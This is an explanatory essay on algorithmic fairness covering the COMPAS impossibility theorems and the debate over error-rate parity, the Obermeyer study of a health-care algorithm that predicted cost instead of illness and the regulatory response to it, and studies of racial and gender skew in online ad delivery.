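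A developer could require equal error rates instead. With an FPR of 0.30 and an FNR of 0.35 for both groups, the same equation gives a PPV of 70% for Black defendants and 58% for white defendants. A flag would then be weaker evidence against a white defendant, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat flagged defendants differently by race.

Barenstein's correction to ProPublica's data lowers both base rates, to roughly 43% and 31% when worked back from his corrected figures. The gap is still wide, so the conflict remains. Moving the threshold does not remove it either. Chouldechova found that COMPAS roughly satisfied predictive parity at cut-off scores of 4 or higher, but that its error rates were unequal throughout that range.

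She also showed how the gap affects people when a flag brings a harsher penalty. If flagged defendants always get the longest permitted term and everyone else gets the shortest, the average sentences of people in two groups who do not reoffend differ by the difference between those terms multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and terms a year apart, among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants. Where a high score brings help, such as drug treatment, the same gap might be an advantage.

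The conflict was known before 2016. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, traces it to 1970s debates over employment tests, when Hunter and Schmidt observed that the two kinds of definition almost always conflict. Long adds that the machine-learning researchers who rediscovered the conflict had largely ignored that work.

### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Chouldechova's result concerns a yes-or-no flag at a chosen threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for the scores themselves, so it does not depend on where anyone puts the threshold. They asked when a risk score can meet three conditions at once:

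- Calibration within groups, in the strong sense above.
- Balance for the negative class, which means that people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class, which means that people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions correspond to equal false positive and false negative rates, but they apply to scores before a threshold is applied. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. With perfect prediction, everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. With equal base rates, a developer can always meet the conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score, although such a score is useless for telling people apart.

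The proof is short. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p have the outcome. By calibration, if 100 people score 0.7, then 70 of them have the outcome, and their scores also add up to 70. The same is true at every score, so the scores of the whole group add up to pN, the number of people with the outcome. Now let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Adding up the same scores by outcome gives (1 − p)N × x + pN × y = pN, which rearranges to

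x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

Under the balance conditions, x and y are the same for both groups. But if the base rates differ, so does p/(1 − p). The two equations can then both hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means prediction is perfect.

Suppose a calibrated score in Broward County averaged 0.60 for both Black and white defendants who were arrested again. Among defendants who were not arrested again, the average would be 0.42 for Black defendants and 0.26 for white defendants. The whole difference comes from p/(1 − p), where p is the share of each group that was arrested again, as in Chouldechova's identity.

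Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it comes close to perfect prediction or the base rates are close to equal. The equation above shows why. If calibration and balance for the positive class hold exactly, and the average scores of people who were not arrested again may differ between groups by only 0.02, then with Broward's base rates, people who were arrested again would need an average score of at least 0.95. No existing recidivism score comes close to that average.

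The theorem also applies to human judges, because the proof doesn't depend on how scores are assigned. A judge who privately sorts defendants into good and bad risks has assigned scores. So has a judge who only decides whether to detain or release, since that puts each defendant into one of two classes with its own rate of rearrest. Returning the decision to people therefore can't remove the conflict. Better statistics can't either, because Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that the decision-maker already knew the true risk for every combination of recorded facts.

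Statistical parity also conflicts with calibration when groups have different base rates. If scores are calibrated within each group, each group's average score equals its base rate, so the averages must differ too.

### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

The two proofs do not show which condition to give up. ProPublica concluded that bias was inevitable, but several philosophers and statisticians argued that there was no real dilemma because unequal error rates were never a sound test of fairness.

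Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that fairness means applying the same risk threshold to everybody, using the most accurate estimates available. Detention before trial harms the person detained but can prevent a violent crime, so it becomes worthwhile at some level of risk. If society would accept detaining four people to prevent one violent crime, the threshold is 25%. In Broward County, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants had a new arrest for violence, so a single 25% threshold produces unequal false positive rates even if every estimate is right.

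They calculated that the least harmful way to equalise those rates would be to detain Black defendants with a risk of 31% or more and white defendants with a risk of 17% or more. (The 2018 text swaps these two figures, which contradicts its own conclusion that white defendants would face too strict a standard.) A white defendant with a 20% risk would then be jailed, while a Black defendant with a 28% risk would be released. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this would harm both groups. White defendants would be detained at a risk that society had decided to tolerate, and Black communities would suffer more crime, since most victims of violent crime know their attacker.

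Changes in false positive rates can also be misleading. Suppose prosecutors began charging many more Black people with minor drug offences, and judges released them all before trial because they posed little risk of violence. The number of Black defendants wrongly detained would stay the same, but the number who never reoffended would grow. The false positive rate would therefore fall, and needless arrests would appear to have made the system fairer.

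Long makes the case with a marking exercise. A teacher has two sections of 30 students. In the first, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In the second, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. In both sections, a paper given a B has a 20% chance of having deserved an A, so 2 of the 10 Bs in the first section and 4 of the 20 in the second are wrong. The false positive rate, meaning the share of A papers that get a B, is therefore 2 in 20, or 10%, in the first section and 4 in 10, or 40%, in the second. Filbert, who wrote an A paper in the second section and got a B, complains that he was four times as likely to be marked down as he would have been in the first. Long replies that moving him would have changed nothing, because the teacher would have marked the same paper by the same standard. Long argues that if Filbert has no reason to wish he were in the other group, he has no complaint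 about how his group was treated.

Long also imagines a high COMPAS score bringing a cash grant instead of detention. Equal false positive rates would then require a higher cutoff for Black defendants, so fewer of them would get grants, which seems an odd result for a fairness rule.

The marking example has a weakness, however. If the teacher marks every paper by the same standard, A papers can do worse in the second section only if they look more like B papers than those in the first section do. Filbert could reasonably ask why. Perhaps a worse tutor taught good students in the second section to write in a style the teacher dislikes. Similarly, the false positive rates in Broward County show that Black defendants who stayed out of trouble looked riskier on paper than white defendants who did so. If that is because the police had arrested them more readily in the past, they have a grievance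 even though identical records received identical scores. Long accepts part of this. He thinks COMPAS may well be miscalibrated as a measure of crime, because it predicts arrests, and that a high false positive rate can do cumulative damage to a community. He would correct the score or raise the threshold for those reasons, but he denies that equalising the rates is a goal in itself.

Hedden's argument works even when base rates are equal. He imagines people who each hold a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and a system that predicts heads whenever that chance is above 50%. No one could predict better, and it is hard to see how the system could be unfair. But if the people are divided between two rooms, it can violate every one of the eleven definitions except calibration. In an invented version with 20 people per room, 15 of the coins in room A land heads 60% of the time and the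 other 5 land heads 20% of the time. In room B, half the coins land heads 70% of the time and half 30%. The expected number of heads is 10 in each room, so the base rates are equal. Yet the system predicts heads for 15 people in room A and 10 in room B, which breaks statistical parity. The false positive rates are 60% in room A and 30% in room B, the false negative rates 10% and 30%, and the positive predictive values 60% and 70%. The system also violates the other definitions apart from calibration, and Hedden concludes that calibration is the only one of the eleven that fairness might require.

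This is a strong argument against treating equal error rates as part of what fairness means. It is less useful for judging a real system, because the coins are labelled with their true chances, while a defendant's true chances are unknown. Hedden limits his claim to predictions, not the decisions people base on them, and allows that a violation may still be evidence of unfairness.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) defends the use of error rates on roughly that ground. She argues that predictive parity concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge does. She compares groups by their ratio of false positives to false negatives. In Broward County, COMPAS produced 805 false positives and 532 false negatives for Black defendants, a ratio of about 1.5, compared with 349 and 461 for white defendants, a ratio of about 0.8.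 Hellman treats such a difference as an important reason to suspect unfairness, not as proof of it. Different base rates can produce the same pattern, so her measure is not a pass-or-fail test, and someone must investigate further. She adds that more accurate predictions would reduce the problem, but that designers are held back by a mistaken belief that the law always forbids them to use race.

Those who reject error rates as a test of fairness must tell the innocent members of a group with a high base rate that a false positive rate of 46%, against 28% for another group, is not unjust in itself. They also rely heavily on calibration, which someone acting in bad faith can easily satisfy. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants by postcode alone. If Black and white residents of each postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated by race, and the bank can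 use them to turn away nearly all Black applicants in poor areas, including those whose income and credit history show that they would repay. Calibration also depends on which groups are checked. COMPAS is roughly calibrated by race but not by sex, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group a person belongs to. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that fairness requires calibration at all, since people do not usually think that a lack of it makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased.

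Unequal error rates do not prove that a score is unfair, but they are a good reason to find out why the records of people who did nothing wrong look worse in one group than in another. Hellman and Hedden nearly share this modest position, which seems to be the strongest in the dispute.

### Combining calibrated scores with equal error rates

The impossibility results rule out less than people often suppose. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) points out that a score can be calibrated within groups while the flag derived from it has equal error rates. Kleinberg's balance conditions apply to the scores and Chouldechova's identity applies to the flag, so neither rules out this combination, provided that the flag's predictive value may differ between groups.

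One way to achieve this is post-processing, or adjusting a finished model's output. Hardt and colleagues' method keeps the score but changes the rule for turning it into a flag. It uses a different rule for each group and decides some cases at random so that both error rates match across groups. But two people with the same risk may then be treated differently because of their group, as with the 31% and 17% thresholds above. In the United States, that can also lead to a claim of disparate treatment, and courts are especially suspicious of any government decision based explicitly on race.

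A developer can instead keep one threshold and make the scores less precise. If the developer gives a group's low-risk and high-risk members the same score, equal to their average risk, the scores remain calibrated, but fewer people may end up above the threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel tried this on the Broward data with a 25% threshold for violence. In 76% of pairs of Black defendants in which only one was arrested for violence, the original scores ranked that defendant higher. By the time the false positive rates of the two races were equal, that figure had fallen to 57%, barely better than chance, and the score was flagging Black defendants mostly at random.

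Other researchers have looked for compromises that give up less. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues showed in *On Fairness and Calibration* that a calibrated score can have equal false negative rates or equal false positive rates across groups, but not both. Equalising only one might suit a case where one mistake is much worse than the other. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, proposed a weaker condition called Spanning. Every calibrated score meets it, and it is compatible with equal error rates. But under Spanning, a score of 70% may no longer mean that the outcome happens 70% of the time. Amsterdam tried to satisfy a fairness definition in practice when it built a model to detect welfare fraud.

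### Whether fairness costs accuracy

Adding a fairness requirement to the most accurate rule for a set of records usually makes the rule less accurate on those records. Critics of fairness requirements describe this loss in terms of public safety, since judges using a less accurate score release more people who go on to commit crimes, or detain more who would not have.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that this reasoning is wrong to measure a score's accuracy against arrest records, because the score's users want to know who commits crimes. If arrest records misstate that, a fairness requirement that moves the score away from them could make it more accurate about who commits crimes.

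Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tested this on ProPublica's dataset, using causal methods to separate the racial bias already in the data from any that a model adds. Regression models of the kind used for COMPAS added bias beyond what was already in the data. They found that applying standard fairness requirements did not reduce what they consider the relevant kind of accuracy, and they report equivalent results for mortgage lending. They also argue that fairness tools can make a score better at predicting violent crime in particular.

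They also say there is no good evidence that Black Americans commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others, because reliable data exist only on who gets arrested. If the true rates were equal, Broward County would fall under one of the impossibility theorem's two exceptions, and a score could in principle satisfy every condition when measured against actual crimes but fail when measured against arrests. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that arrest data are biased, especially for minor offences, but think the gap in arrests for violence reflects a real difference produced by past social and economic discrimination.

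Cofone and Khern-am-nuai have shown that a biased label can make fairness appear to reduce accuracy when it does not. To show that this happened in Broward County, they would need to know how far arrest records differ from actual crime, and they say no such data exist. Their causal estimates also face the objection that nobody can vary race while holding the rest of a person's life fixed. The argument should apply to other systems whose labels are suspect, but it gives less reason to expect fairness without a loss of accuracy where the label is sound, such as whether a borrower repaid.

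Even then, a developer who looks for alternative models may be able to reduce a disparity with little or no loss of accuracy. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), who found that a prediction problem almost always has several models that are about equally accurate. Some of these will have smaller gaps between groups than others. In American employment law, such models could help a claimant at the third step of a disparate impact case, which depends on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, thinks the terms of the whole debate are too favourable to the organisations that use these systems. He argues that most definitions of bias amount to a departure from maximum profit, and that researchers should instead study how automated decisions affect people's welfare.

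### Whether an algorithm can be fair on its own

Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on fairness in machine learning, now argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that fairness is a property of the whole process by which an institution makes decisions. That process includes the institution's officials, its appeals procedure and the policy it is carrying out. On this view, an algorithm alone can't be fair or unfair. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) similarly argues that the impossibility results seem to block reform only because researchers have defined fairness too formally.

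Narayanan argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, it would still be questionable to jail people for crimes they have not committed, using a score they can't easily challenge. He cites a survey in which Stevenson and Mayson (2022) asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Respondents considered even short periods in jail so harmful that Stevenson and Mayson concluded no existing risk tool could identify anyone dangerous enough to justify detention. If they are right, the 25% threshold in Corbett-Davies and Goel's example is far too low, and equalising error rates around it would only spread unjust detention more evenly.

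Officials can also change the effect of a score. After Kentucky introduced risk assessment for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Stevenson (2018) found that this was because judges in different counties responded differently, not because the score was more biased than the judges. Judges in mostly white rural counties began releasing many more people, while judges in racially mixed cities changed their habits less, and an audit of the score would have missed this. Within any one county, releases rose by similar amounts for both races.

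Narayanan cites hiring software as an example of fairness testing used as a distraction. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has allowed an independent test of whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists found that one video-interview tool, Retorio, gave a candidate a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool like that could satisfy statistical parity and still be worthless. Narayanan identifies three kinds of problems that fairness definitions don't address: institutions that were already broken, a lack of explanations and appeals, and political disagreements, such as how far a company must go to offset past segregation. He thinks the political disagreements should be settled through democratic politics rather than by a formula.

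The best reply to Narayanan begins with his own concessions. He names a few cases in which the algorithm was a large part of the problem and public pressure got it changed or withdrawn. British police, for example, altered their Harm Assessment Risk Tool after concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. If Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are right that models add bias beyond what is in their data, there will be more such cases, and studying only the institution will not reveal them. Narayanan also says that it has been harder to win proper appeals than to get statistical disparities fixed, which is a reason to fix the disparities while the campaign for appeals continues.

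He still accepts group fairness measures as diagnostics, though never as targets. Researchers discovered what had happened in Kentucky by comparing release rates by race and county. They measured the decisions judges actually made, which is a better way to find unfairness than examining the score alone.

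## A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

In 2019, researchers could compare a health-care algorithm's predictions with patients' actual health, because the hospital that used it also kept records of how ill its patients were. No equivalent check was possible in Broward County, where arrest records couldn't be compared with a list of the crimes people had committed. The health-care algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, but cost was a poor measure of who needed help.

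### What the algorithm was for

American hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes for people with complex illnesses. Patients get specially trained nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help coordinating their treatment, which should prevent some of the crises that put them in hospital. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to choose whom to enrol. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

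Ideally, the software would predict how much each patient would gain from the programme. That is hard because nobody can observe the same patient with and without the programme. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will gain the most, so the software only has to predict needs.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used of these tools at a large academic hospital. The tool scored patients using data from the previous year's insurance claims: age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for enrolment in the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their primary-care doctor, who received background information and considered whether the programme would help.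 Because a high score brought a benefit, the tool harmed the patients it missed.

### Same score, different health

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, from 2013 to 2015. The researchers compared each score with the patient's health and costs in the year it was meant to predict. They measured health from medical records, mainly by counting active chronic conditions, and costs from insurance claims.

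| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Cost of care, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost of care, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The difference in blood sugar alone was of a size that earlier research had linked to a 30% difference in death rates.

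Costs, however, were within about 4% of each other. The score was close to calibrated by race when measured against cost, and the small remaining gaps did not give white patients a stronger claim to a place.

The researchers simulated a selection without the health gap to measure its effect. They swapped white patients above the threshold with Black patients below it who had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's most quoted result, but a hospital shouldn't expect it from a better model. The simulation relied on knowing how ill patients turned out to be, and it only replaced white patients with Black patients, so very sick white patients below the threshold stayed there.

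### How an accurate prediction of cost misjudges need

The algorithm's label was a patient's total medical spending in the following year. Suppose that Anna and Ben each have four chronic conditions, and that the programme takes anyone with a predicted cost of $12,000 or more. Anna lives near a clinic and sees specialists regularly. Ben can't easily leave work for appointments, so he gets less treatment for the same illnesses. (The figures are invented.)

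| | Conditions | Spending per condition | Predicted and actual cost | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4 | $3,000 | $12,000 | Yes |
| Ben | 4 | $2,400 | $9,600 | No |
| Ben, after a fifth diagnosis | 5 | $2,400 | $12,000 | Yes |

The prediction is correct in every row, but Ben still has to become sicker than Anna to get the same score. He has five conditions when she has four, which is close to the 4.8 and 3.8 in the real data. More data or a better model wouldn't help him, because a perfect forecast of his costs would still be $9,600. Leaving out race wouldn't help either, because the inputs already include his lower spending last year.

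In the hospital's records, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The gap was $1,144 when the researchers held the specific illnesses constant. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active conditions than white patients but cost only 12% more.

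Obermeyer and colleagues could not say exactly why less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Poorer patients may struggle to reach a doctor even when they have insurance, because of transport, work or childcare, and race is correlated with income. Race may also affect care directly, through doctors' prejudices or patients' distrust. The researchers cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

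Barocas and Selbst had listed the choice of label among the ways bias enters a model, and this algorithm is an unusually clear example. It also weakens the case for relying on calibration as a test of fairness. Calibration is always measured against some recorded outcome, and this score was calibrated to spending but not to illness.

### Testing other labels

The developers had practical reasons to choose cost. The programmes exist partly to save money, and insurers already hold complete records of what they spend. In *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost was "a very efficient way to summarize" a person's needs and required no cleaning of the data. The whole industry judged its products by how accurately they predicted cost. The Society of Actuaries used this measure to rank ten widely used algorithms, including this one, so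 a tool could have done very well and still had this fault.

But care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. The researchers therefore trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. They tested each model on patients it had not been trained on. The table shows what share of all costs and conditions each model's top 3% of patients accounted for, and how many of those patients were Black.

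| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to active conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The change made the model worse at finding the most expensive patients, but the two models were almost equally good at identifying costs a programme might prevent (18.2% and 18.7%). A third model, trained to predict avoidable costs, did better than the total-cost model on both avoidable costs and illness, so even a hospital that cared only about saving money had a reason to stop using total cost.

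Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each score band, keeping each band's actual enrolment rate, the figure would have been 18.3%. The difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

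### Working with the manufacturer

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the work on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same problem. Among patients with equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients.

The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This result came from past data, and the researchers, who were working unpaid, hoped to build the improvement into a later version of the product. The reduction is still impressive for a change that needed no adjustment by race and no fairness constraint of the kind Hardt and colleagues proposed.

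The researchers could diagnose the fault because they had far more access than ProPublica had to COMPAS. They had the inputs, the scores, the label and several later outcomes for the same people. Comparing the scores with medical records revealed the disparity. Comparing them with costs showed that the model predicted spending as its developer intended, so the disparity was not simply a failure to predict Black patients' spending. An audit that had only the scores and the spending would have found very little wrong. Having the inputs also allowed the researchers to train replacement models and test whether a different label changed the results.

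### The response from regulators and the company

The study did not name the product, but New York's financial and health regulators identified it as Impact Pro in a letter to its owner, UnitedHealth Group, on 25 October 2019, the day after publication. According to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, they told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. They considered the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not". In December, Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden asked five large insurers and two federal agencies what they were doing about such bias, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Booker calls on CMS, UnitedHealth, BCBS & more to address bias*.

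UnitedHealth said it appreciated the researchers' confirmation that the model was "highly predictive of cost". The model did predict cost well, but the bias came from using cost as a measure of illness. The company added that the score was only one of many things hospitals should consider, the most important being the doctor's expertise. Fierce Healthcare's article *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quoted an industry analyst, Cynthia Burghard, who asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how one medical centre had used it. The manufacturer's national data suggest that the scores were biased well beyond one hospital. It is unclear how much doctors elsewhere corrected the scores, but those at the hospital in the study hardly did.

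### The federal rule on clinical tools

The main federal rule on biased clinical tools had a different origin. According to the National Law Review, civil rights officials at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) first became aware of the issue through states' triage standards during the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2024, HHS included decision tools in its new regulations under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The provision, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), has three parts:

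- Hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through tools that support decisions about patient care.
- They must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use any of those traits as an input.
- For each tool they find, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The ban took effect in July 2024 and the other two duties in May 2025. The HHS Office for Civil Rights explained them in *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025). One example is a kidney-function equation that gives a different result when a doctor enters "Black", which has led to fewer referrals to specialists. A hospital could comply by switching to the version without race.

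The rule fits that example better than it fits Impact Pro, because the duty to look for risky tools depends on their inputs, and Impact Pro's fault was in the outcome it was trained to predict. The duty would have covered the version in the study only because it used age and sex. The duty would not cover a cost model without those inputs, although the general ban would still apply. The office suggests asking vendors about a tool's inputs, but not about the outcome it predicts. It also suggests auditing tools in real use, which could reveal this kind of bias if the hospital compared patients' scores with their health. The National Health Law Program, in *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms*, welcomed the rule but noted that many health-care tools fall outside its definition.

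The provision survived a court challenge to the 2024 regulations. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. A June notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed that the rest remained in force.

A change to the regulations under another law may matter more for cases like this one. On 23 July 2026, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. It will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. The change took effect immediately and without public comment. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, pointed out that a 2001 Supreme Court decision had already stopped individuals from bringing disparate-impact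 claims under Title VI themselves. They had depended on federal agencies to act on disparate impact, which HHS will no longer do.

Nothing in the study suggests that anyone at the manufacturer meant to disadvantage Black patients, so Title VI now offers little protection against a similar tool. Section 1557's ban on discrimination "on the basis of race" still applies, but its wording does not settle whether that includes unintended harm. The department that enforces Section 1557 has just rejected the view that Title VI covers unintended harm.

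### Cost-based scores since 2019

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) describes algorithms for these programmes as often designed to predict future medical spending. This suggests that the practice continued after the scandal, but doesn't show how many hospitals still follow it.

Bad labels have become easier to detect. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method called AEquity on a claims dataset with the same three candidate labels: total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. A sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race, was enough to identify the label that produced the least bias. But the method can only identify a better label if someone has already collected it.

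Researchers who know about the problem can still test for the wrong thing. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* (2024) built models for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The researchers knew that unequal access to care could make a model underestimate risk for minority patients, and they compared error rates by race for predictions of emergency visits and hospital stays. For the cost predictions, they compared predicted with actual spending in each racial group, a check that Impact Pro had passed despite its bias.

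## Online advertising: who is shown which ad

A Google search for Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard computer scientist, once brought up an ad headed "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?". The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sells background reports compiled from public records and had no arrest record for her. Searches for "Jill Foley", "Jill Schneider" and "Jill James" brought up Instant Checkmate ads without the word "arrest", although the company's database held arrest records under all three names.

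### Arrest ads beside people's names

Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, tested whether this was a pattern. She took 63 first names, nearly all from earlier research on names given mainly to Black or mainly to white babies. She searched the web for real people with those first names and collected 2,184 full names. Among the people whose photographs she could find, 88% of those with Black-associated names were Black and 96% of those with white-associated names were white. In September and October 2012, she searched for each full name once on google.com and once on reuters.com, a news site that carried Google's ads. She cleared the browser's history each time so that one search would not affect the next.

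| Instant Checkmate ads | Black-associated names | White-associated names |
|---|---|---|
| Shown on reuters.com | 488 | 638 |
| Of these, containing "arrest" | 291 (60%) | 308 (48%) |
| Shown on google.com | 366 | 66 |
| Of these, suggesting an arrest | 335 (92%) | 53 (80%) |

Both differences in wording were statistically significant. The percentages for google.com understate the gap, because Black-associated names also brought up far more of the company's ads. Per 100 searches, an ad suggesting an arrest appeared about 40 times for the 835 Black-associated names Sweeney searched for and about 4 times for the 1,349 white-associated names. Sweeney doesn't explain why so many white-associated names brought up none of the company's ads on Google.

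The ads appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record under the name searched. An employer looking up an applicant could see an ad asking whether the applicant had been arrested, and never pay to find out.

Sweeney could not establish who was responsible, because she had no access to the click records that could have shown the cause. Instant Checkmate might have supplied the arrest wording more often for Black-associated names, but its founders told her that they gave Google the same text for groups of last names, regardless of first name. If that is true, users' clicks may have caused the difference. Google let an advertiser submit several versions of an ad, showed them equally often at first, and then favoured whichever got more clicks. If people clicked "Arrested?" more often beside Black-associated names, Google's software would have shown it more often beside those names,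 without anyone at either company instructing it to consider race. Sweeney also suggested that Google's method of storing ads for quick delivery might have favoured some versions.

### How an ad reaches a person

On a platform such as Facebook, an advertiser writes the ad, chooses an audience, and sets a budget and a goal, such as clicks. Whenever there is space to show somebody an ad, the platform holds an auction among all the ads aimed at that person. It usually places the bids itself, within each advertiser's budget. The highest bid doesn't necessarily win, because the platform also predicts how likely this person is to respond. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

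total value = bid × predicted chance of a response + ad quality

Suppose a timber company offers $1 a click and targets every adult in a town. The platform predicts 20 clicks per 1,000 views from men and 10 from women. Leaving ad quality aside, 1,000 views are worth $20 if the viewers are men and $10 if they are women. If the rival ads are worth $15 for everybody, the timber ad wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. The women who would have clicked never see it. (The figures are invented, and real bids vary from one auction to the next, so a real audience would be less lopsided.)

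Competition can have the same effect even when the predictions are equal. If the timber ad were worth $20 for everybody, but shops were bidding $25 for women and $15 for men, the ad would again reach only men. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, found signs of this on Facebook. They ran identical ads with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% men at very low budgets and under 45% men at high ones, as one would expect if women cost more to reach.

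### Job and housing ads with identical targeting

Ali and colleagues then bought ads for 11 kinds of job, each linked to real vacancies. They ran every ad for 24 hours, at the same time, with the same audience and bidding strategy. Facebook told advertisers the sex of the people an ad reached but not their race, so the researchers built an audience from North Carolina's voter records, which state race. They took white voters from one set of media markets and Black voters from another. Facebook did report location, and location now indicated race. (About 10% of the ads went to people outside those areas, whose race they couldn't infer.)

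Ads for jobs in the lumber industry reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female, and the audience for taxi company job ads was 75% Black. Ads for janitor jobs reached an audience that was more than 65% female and more than 75% Black.

The audiences for housing ads differed by race but hardly by sex. The estimated white share ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses for sale, which doesn't fit any simple assumption about race and wealth. The audience for luxury rentals was much like that of a baseline ad that only linked to Google's home page, so the ads for cheap houses were the ones with an unusual audience.

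The content of the ads is the remaining explanation for these gaps, because neither the advertiser's choices nor competition from other advertisers can account for them. The advertiser made the same choices for every job. All the job ads competed for the same people at the same time, so they faced the same rivals. Rivals who bid heavily for women could have pushed all 11 audiences towards men, but they could not have sent lumber jobs to men and cashier jobs to women.

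An ad's content could affect who is shown it because users react to it or because Facebook's software classifies it in advance. To test which, the researchers took pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98% transparent. People saw a white square, but the file still contained the image data. When the ads targeted all American users, those with invisible "male" pictures reached an audience of about 60% men, and those with "female" pictures about 45% men. Viewers could not have reacted to a difference they couldn't see, so software had almost certainly classified the images. In another test, the researchers swapped the pictures on a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad after six and a half hours. The sex ratios of the two audiences reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often men and women clicked.

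The ads with invisible pictures were not for jobs, so clicks during the 24 hours may still have caused some of the skew in the job ads. Ali and colleagues also point out that they measured only their own ads, and that other ads for lumberjack jobs might reach different people.

The researchers had no objection to Facebook showing ads for cosmetics or country music to the people it expected to be interested. Jobs and housing are different because American law forbids discrimination in advertising them. A woman can buy a magazine aimed at men to see what employers are offering them, but she cannot look up the Facebook ads she was not shown. Facebook could reply that fewer women want lumber jobs and that the system is meant to find interested people, but the system predicts clicks, which are a poor guide to who would take the job or do it well. As with the hospital algorithm that predicted cost,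 the platform has chosen an outcome that is easy to record and closely tied to its own revenue.

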